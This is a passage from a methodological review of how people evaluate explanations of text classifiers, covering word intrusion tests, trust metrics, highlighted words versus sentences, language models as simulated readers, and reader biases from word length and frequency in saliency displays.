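When the whole list is junk, its score depends on the choice of intruder. The averaging formula that Mor and colleagues tested ranked "castle", "boys", "visited", "wars" and "kumar" at the top of one list. If the intruder is "disappointed", readers will find it easily because it is the only opinion word, and the junk list will score close to 1. An intruder from the same formula's list for the other class would be as arbitrary as the rest, so readers would find it only about one time in six.

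Another limitation of word intrusion is that it tests whether words belong together, not whether they fit the class. "Posting", "Host" and "Re" form an obvious group, and anyone would spot "belief" as the intruder, so a list of message headers would pass the test as a description of atheism. Also asking readers which class each word suits, as Löfström and colleagues do, would reveal the problem.

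### Labelling with help

In many applications, people decide on the label themselves and use the classifier as an aid. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a measure for this situation that combines agreement with speed. The information transfer rate is

ITR = I(human labels, classifier's predictions) / t

where t is the average time per text and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one set of labels reveals about the other. Annotators label texts with and without explanations, and a good explanation should raise the rate.

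For two equally common classes, with errors spread evenly between them, a person who matches the other labels in a share a of the texts transfers

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits per text

Someone who matches 80 per cent of the labels at 10 seconds per text scores 0.28 bits per text, or 0.028 bits per second. Someone who matches 70 per cent at 4 seconds per text scores 0.12 bits per text, but 0.030 bits per second. So the measure ranks the faster, less accurate person higher. It also gives the maximum score for accuracy to someone who swaps the two labels throughout, because reversed answers carry the same information. Accuracy and time are therefore worth reporting separately.

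Schmidt and Biessmann define trust as a ratio of two such rates:

trust = ITR between person and classifier / ITR between person and true labels

A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that the person trusts the classifier too much, and a ratio below 1 that they trust it too little. If a person matches the classifier on 90 per cent of texts and the correct label on 80 per cent, the ratio is 0.53/0.28, or 1.9.

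*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that this ratio measures agreement, not reliance. Someone who never looks at the classifier's output but misreads the same sarcastic reviews as the classifier will also get a ratio above 1. The paper proposes showing participants a task without the classifier's answer or explanation and letting them choose to do it themselves or leave it to the classifier.

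Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's third task shows how strongly a prediction can influence people. Participants tried to name a text's true class without seeing the text. They saw an uncertain prediction, the probabilities, and evidence for and against the prediction. With random words as evidence on the Amazon reviews, they scored 0.53 when the classifier was right and −0.43 when it was wrong, so most of them evidently followed the prediction. Real explanations hardly changed this, and the best average over right and wrong predictions was 0.10 on the reviews and 0.17 on the abstracts.

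Some explanations did help people correct the classifier. The classifier labelled one computer science abstract as physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". Because these phrases did not fit physics, the explanation helped a participant, who recognised them as computer science terms and confidently chose the right class. The classifier had given that class a probability of at most 0.08.

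Löfström and colleagues also asked six experts, three of them senior media researchers, to code six articles with highlighted words. On the two articles the classifier got right, 11 of 12 answers matched the original label, compared with 7 of 12 on the two it got confidently wrong. The experts often found words that supported a wrong prediction, and Löfström and colleagues warn that explanations can persuade people of errors. The study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because no expert coded the articles without them and some articles were hard to classify regardless.

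### Sentences instead of words

Zafar and colleagues compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences. Crowdworkers on the site Toloka labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. The site randomly assigned each worker to texts with no highlights, important words highlighted, or important sentences highlighted. Both kinds of highlighting marked about 10 per cent of the text, based on scores that explained a BERT classifier's predictions.

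| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct labels | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Film reviews: seconds per text | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Wikipedia articles: correct labels | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia articles: seconds per text | 46 | 63 | 41 |

Zafar and colleagues' tests of accuracy don't support their conclusion that sentences work significantly better than words. The p-values for comparing the two were 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for the articles, both above their corrected threshold of 0.017.

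The clearest difference in accuracy is that highlighted words made people worse at labelling film reviews. Calculated from the published figures, the 7-point gap between highlighted words and no highlights has a p-value of about 0.0004 if every answer is independent. But the answers are not independent, because each worker had to finish 50 texts to get paid. The 2,150 answers on reviews therefore come from about 43 people, and the 1,950 on articles from about 39. A few careless workers in one condition could produce a gap of several points.

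The Wikipedia articles in the collection average 2,603 words, which would take most people around ten minutes to read. Workers spent about a minute or less on each, so they must have skimmed if the survey used articles of typical length. The difference in time might arise because a skimming reader can read a highlighted sentence on its own but has to look for the context of scattered words. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help more on difficult texts.

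The deletion test gave the opposite result. With SHAP scores and BERT, the experimenters had to remove on average 15 per cent of a film review to change the prediction when they removed the most important words first, but 61 per cent when they removed whole sentences. Even an important sentence contains many words that don't affect the output but help a reader make sense of the highlight. Deleting the sentence removes those words too, which raises the percentage.

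Zafar and colleagues also argue that sentence scores are more stable than token scores. They trained the same BERT model twice on film reviews, from different random starting points. The top quarter of sentences was identical in 53 per cent of the texts, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. An exact match is much easier for sentences, because an average review has only ten and the top quarter is two or three. But two random choices of that size would match at most about 2 per cent of the time, so chance does not explain most of the matches.

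### Language models as readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model do the guessing. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three small models from 2024 would answer questions about a passage. It saw the passage, a question, the small model's answer and a second question, and predicted the answer to the second question with and without an explanation of the first answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions:

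| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Important sentence and tokens | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Important parts, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

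Quoting the most important sentence helped a lot, but naming the most important token had no effect. Adding tokens to the sentence reduced the gain. When another language model rewrote the important parts as smooth prose, the result was far less useful than the plain quotation.

This fits Zafar and colleagues' preference for sentences, but the task was answering questions, not classifying text. One word from a passage rarely determines how a model will answer a different question, whereas "terrific" may well determine whether a classifier calls a review positive. Nguyen had expected single-word explanations to work worse on tasks where individual words are not predictive.

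Some explanations may also have helped GPT-5-mini answer the question rather than understand the model. When it received Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, three quarters of its gain when predicting Llama's answers.

Hong and Roth acknowledge that it is still unclear whether such readers behave like people. They repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 and got a similar overall pattern, but two language models can respond alike and still differ from people. They also trained a smaller model on the explanations and checked whether this helped it imitate the original model. For explanations based on importance scores, the results of this test correlated weakly or negatively with those from GPT-5-mini, although each correlation seems to be based on only six values.

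An earlier study does compare simulated readers with people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a simple predictor, not a language model, to do Hase and Bansal's guessing task on the income data:

| Explanation | Simulated reader, 16 training examples | Simulated reader, 1,000 training examples | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
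| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |

The three conditions fall in the same order for the simulated reader as for the students. That would happen by chance one time in six, and the students' intervals overlap. The simulated reader was also far more accurate than the students, even with only 16 training examples. It received the explanation of the record it had to predict, which may have given away the answer, whereas Hase and Bansal took care to prevent this.

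A language model is most likely to differ from an ordinary reader on rare tokens. It has probably been trained on enough news text to recognise "ONDON" as part of a Reuters dateline, and enough film criticism to predict that "quentin" and "clint" might go with praise, which most of Nguyen's workers missed. A language model could therefore rate a list as intuitive when people would find it baffling. To check this directly, a researcher could give a language model the highlighted texts from Nguyen's experiment and compare its mistakes with the workers', item by item. A similar overall score would not be enough, because the model could reach it by failing on different texts.

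### An odd word in each task

A guessing task measures whether the highlighted words as a whole point to the right class, so a method can score well even if each explanation includes several useless words, such as a stray "kumar" in the explanation of a positive review. When Nguyen replaced two of the ten highlighted words with random ones, correct guesses on correctly classified positive reviews fell only from 94 to 90 per cent. With eight of the ten replaced, workers still guessed 74 per cent of these reviews correctly.

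A reader choosing between two classifiers would probably count "kumar" against the classifier, even if the explanation method had included the word by mistake. In a labelling task, the word does harm only if it changes or slows the reader's answer, which is unlikely when the review is plainly positive.

Sorting words into classes is a much more sensitive test, because readers judge each word separately. But they would reject both "clint" and "kumar" as signs of a positive review, although Nguyen's classifier had learned to treat "clint" as one. The test can show that neither name makes sense to readers, but not which one the classifier relies on.

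## How readers misjudge highlighted words

Two people can interpret the same highlights differently. A dark red word has a high importance score, but a reader may think it mattered little because it is short or only a full stop. Schuff and colleagues measured such misjudgements in three experiments with 135 people.

### Rating one word at a time

In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, presented as input to a sentiment classifier. The strength of the red behind each word showed its importance score. For each sentence, participants rated how important one randomly chosen word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The scores were random numbers, drawn separately for each participant, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length, meaning or frequency.

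Nobody can say which rating a given shade of red ought to get. Schuff and colleagues therefore looked for anything other than the colour that shifted the ratings, using a generalised additive mixed model. Such a model predicts each rating by adding up a separate curve for each factor, so the curve for word length shows the effect of length with colour and the other factors held constant. It also allows for differences between people, such as a participant who rates everything highly:

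predicted score = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(word frequency) + … + adjustment for the participant

Six cut-off points on this continuous scale separate the seven ratings. In the first experiment, the cut-off points are about 2 units apart, so an effect of 2 units moves a rating by about one point.

The second experiment had 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking system. The third had 60 new participants, English reviews and real scores from Integrated Gradients. The table shows which factors had a significant effect of their own:

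| Factor | Effect on the rating | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | darker words higher | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | longer words higher, up to a point | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | direction not stated | no | no | yes |
| Sentence length | lower in longer sentences | yes | yes | no |
| Time in the experiment | ratings rise | yes | yes | no |
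| Colour rank in the sentence | lower if other words are darker | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment | strongly positive or negative words higher | yes | not tested | no |
| Position in the sentence | direction not stated | no | yes | no |
| Capitalisation | capitalised words higher | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | times and numbers higher | no | yes | no |

Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants mostly read the highlights as intended. Schuff and colleagues graph the other curves but don't give their sizes in rating points. They do give figures for capitals and grammatical roles in the German experiment, where a rating point is about 1.7 units. Words entirely in capitals scored 1.9 units (about one point) higher than lower-case words, though the standard error was 0.96. A capital first letter added only 0.4 units. Expressions of time such as "today" scored 1.7 units higher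 than punctuation marks.

Word length was the only factor that distorted ratings in all three experiments. In English, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, where words are longer, ratings levelled off at about 15 letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise but not the fall.

The effect of sentiment suggests that people based their answers partly on which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear "why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". If a classifier had relied on the full stop, even a perfectly faithful highlight would have failed to convey that.

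### What the experiments show about word frequency

The curve for word frequency was flat in the first two experiments but not in the third, whichever of three displays participants saw. The first two experiments used random scores, while the third used Integrated Gradients scores, which depend on the words. If rarer words tended to get darker colours, the model had to separate the effects of frequency and colour statistically, which is less reliable than random assignment.

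In the first two experiments, the effect of a word's length on its rating also depended on how common the word was (p < 0.0001 for English and p = 0.005 for German).

A flat curve is weak evidence that rarity makes no difference. Schuff and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia text and seem to have used the plain frequencies, not their logarithms, since one of their reference values is 0.04, or one word in 25. On that scale, a word that occurs once per million words differs by only about 0.0001 from one that occurs 100 times. The curve therefore mostly shows how words like "the" differ from all others, and "touching" and a misspelt name would be at almost the same point. To learn how readers react to one-off tokens, researchers would have to repeat the analysis with logarithms, which should be possible because the ratings are public.

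### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third experiment. One changes the colours to cancel the expected misjudgement. The model from the first experiment predicts how important a word will seem in its sentence and how important the same score would seem in a neutral reference context:

bias = predicted score in the sentence − predicted score in the reference context

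The software makes the word slightly lighter if the bias is positive and slightly darker if it is negative. It goes through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's colour alters the ranks of the others. In the published examples, this removes 76 to 100 per cent of the bias, but only according to the model's own predictions.

The other remedy replaces the colours with a bar for each word. Every bar has the same area to fill, so a long word gets no more ink than a short one. Each participant saw 50 sentences with each display. These factors still had significant effects:

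| Factor | Original colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour or bar rank | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Time in the experiment | no | no | yes |
| Sentiment | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |
| Capitalisation | no | yes | no |

Bars removed the effect of word length, as intended, but the corrected colours did worse. Schuff and colleagues credit them with removing the effect of time, but that effect was not significant with the original colours in this experiment (p = 0.26), so there was little to remove. There were also more distorting factors after the correction than before. This may be partly because the correction's reference context includes a word length of 24.6 letters, although Schuff and colleagues had dropped all words of 20 letters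 or more before fitting the model.

Neither remedy removed the effect of word frequency. Bars also lowered the ratings overall by about 0.4 points, and corrected colours raised them by about 0.7. A study that shows one explanation method in colour and another as bars would therefore not compare the methods fairly.

### Neighbouring words

A word's neighbours can also change how important it seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked people to rate the importance of one word in each of 150 Wikipedia sentences, presented as input to a fact-checking system. The scores behind the words' colours were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP for another 36. For example, the colour of "New" or "since" might affect how people rate "York" in the phrase "in New York since its IPO".

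Jacovi and colleagues distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from unrelated ones. They counted two words as a phrase if the words belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often in seven million Wikipedia sentences. This definition includes "ice hockey" but not "of the".

They found that a darker neighbour can make a word seem more important (assimilation) or less important (contrast).

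| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | assimilation (p = 0.038) | not significant (p = 0.49) |
| Left, unrelated | contrast (p = 0.002) | not significant (p = 0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | not significant (p = 0.58) | assimilation or contrast, depending on the word's own score (p = 0.01) |
| Right, unrelated | contrast (p = 0.049) | not significant (p = 0.06) |

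With random scores, a dark "New" makes "York" seem more important if "York" has a medium score, while a dark "since" makes it seem less important. But no type of neighbour had a significant effect in both experiments. Jacovi and colleagues suggest the results differ because the SHAP scores within a sentence depend on one another. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed to the difference. Neighbours can probably affect a rating, but it is unclear which ones do.

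The effects of neighbouring words also look small. Jacovi and colleagues don't report effect sizes in rating points, but with random scores the test statistic was 581 for the word's own colour and at most 1.5 for any type of neighbour.

The study's measure of how often two words occur together has a known weakness: it gives the highest possible value to two words that each occur only once, side by side. Rare names such as "Udo Dirkschneider" are among the top pairs, so the results for phrases may be partly due to names. If the results hold for names, highlighting a first name could make readers think an unimportant surname mattered to the classifier.

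The experiments also served as replications. Word length and time in the experiment again had significant effects with both kinds of score. Word frequency had no significant effect with either (p = 0.84 and p = 0.64), so its separate effect has appeared in only one of five experiments. Jacovi and colleagues report reproducing the effect of capitalisation with both kinds of score, but their p-value for SHAP is 0.71.

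### Bars and colours in later studies

People may read bars more accurately, but they don't necessarily like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 article abstracts by type of study. A language model suggested the type, and the display marked the words with the model's highest attention scores. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the marked words' helpfulness at 2.58 out of 5 when a coloured background showed the scores, and at 1.75 when bars under the words did. Bars also caused the most frustration, at 49 out of 100 compared with 30 for coloured backgrounds. The ratings come from only five people, who had little enthusiasm for any kind of highlighting.

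In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) tested whether the display changes how well people think they understand a classifier. They built a sentiment classifier that adds up fixed word scores, so its explanations were certain to be faithful. It made mistakes that people could learn to expect, such as calling "Wasn't good..." positive. Two hundred participants, in eight groups of 25, studied 20 of its predictions and then guessed its output for new sentences. Depending on the group, they saw coloured words, bars or no explanation, and some could also try out their own sentences. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

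Participants who saw coloured words found the classifier more predictable than those who saw bars (p = 0.01), but the display had no significant effect on how many outputs they guessed correctly. Those who saw colours also trusted the classifier less than those who saw bars. A researcher who asked only about predictability would therefore prefer colours, one who asked only about trust would prefer bars, and one who counted correct guesses would find no clear difference. (Both displays showed how much a word mattered but not whether it pushed towards positive or negative, which may be why they didn't help people guess.)

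Schuff, Adel and Vu added random noise to the word scores in two further groups, which saw no explanations. Participants made significantly more wrong guesses but found the classifier just as predictable as before. The researchers suspect people relied on their own sense of a sentence's sentiment and mistook this for knowledge of the classifier. The same mistake could affect ratings of explanations, since a highlighted "terrible" makes sense to anyone who has read the review.

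Some readers object to highlighting in general. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake review detection, most participants disliked highlighted words. They wanted to know why the words mattered, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights". A low rating from such a reader is weak evidence that the method chose the wrong words.

### What a rating mixes together

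None of these experiments had readers judge whether an explanation made sense. But readers have to take in the highlights before they can judge that, so some of the same distortions will probably affect their answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rating rises by 0.1 points for each extra letter in the average length of the highlighted words, up to eight letters. If one method highlights words averaging seven letters and another highlights words averaging four, the first will score 0.3 points higher even if the two are equally good.

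Rare words are on average longer than common ones, so weighting by rarity could raise an explanation's ratings through word length, even if the words were no more meaningful. Word clouds may add to the problem, because a 12-letter name takes up about three times the space of "dull" at the same type size. However, nobody in these experiments rated a word cloud.

A rare word could also get a lower rating because readers may not know it. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a study of how people interpret the word lists of topic models, argues that a word stands out if the reader can easily recall encountering it. One participant recognised a list with "mutex" and "locking" from a university course on operating systems, but another reader might have found it meaningless. Overall, rarity could therefore raise or lower a rating.

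Research on ordinary reading also suggests that length matters more than frequency. In an eye-tracking experiment in Spanish, *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that people looked longer at long words, rare words and words that were hard to predict from the preceding text. The standardised effect of length was 0.27, compared with 0.09 for unpredictability and 0.07 for rarity. People can look longer at a word without thinking it important, but a study that controls only for frequency would probably miss the largest influence, length.

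### Controls for word properties

The simplest control is a set of randomly chosen words. The studies by Nguyen and by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni both included one, but in guessing and choosing tasks rather than rating tasks. Many randomly chosen words are ones like "the" and "is", so they differ from the words LIME picks in length and frequency as well as relevance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* used random highlights with the same number of tokens as the real ones, but only to test faithfulness. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) presents a word-highlighting tool and acknowledges that it does not correct for the effect of word length.

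A stricter baseline would replace each highlighted word with another word of similar length and frequency. None of the studies named here did this with readers. Suppose people rate the highlighted words 5.0 out of 7, the matched words 4.2 and completely random words 3.0. The highlighted words beat the random words by 2.0 points, but any words of similar length and frequency would gain 1.2 of those points, so only the remaining 0.8 is evidence that the method chose well.

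For a whole heat map, a researcher could shuffle the scores among words of similar length and frequency. This keeps the number of dark words the same, which matters because people judge colours relative to one another. A short sentence may not have suitable words to swap, so the method works better for long texts and for class word lists, where the replacements can come from the whole collection.

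Matching should not extend to sentiment. If every replacement for "dreadful" had to be equally negative, the baseline would make as much sense as the explanation, and the comparison would remove the difference the researcher wants to measure.

The alternative is to record each word's properties and control for them statistically, as Schuff and colleagues and Jacovi and colleagues did. This requires many ratings and works best when the scores are random. They cannot be random in a study that compares real explanation methods. Log frequency would be better than plain frequency, and participants could also say whether they know each word.

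Ratings also drift during a session. In the first English experiment, they were still rising after 150 sentences, so a few practice items would not eliminate the drift. If each participant sees the explanation methods in a different order, the drift affects every method about equally.

Matching is most useful for rare words. If "unwatchable" is on the list for negative reviews, its replacement could be an 11-letter surname that is just as rare. A reader who finds "unwatchable" more sensible than the surname cannot be responding to length or rarity, because both are the same for the two words.
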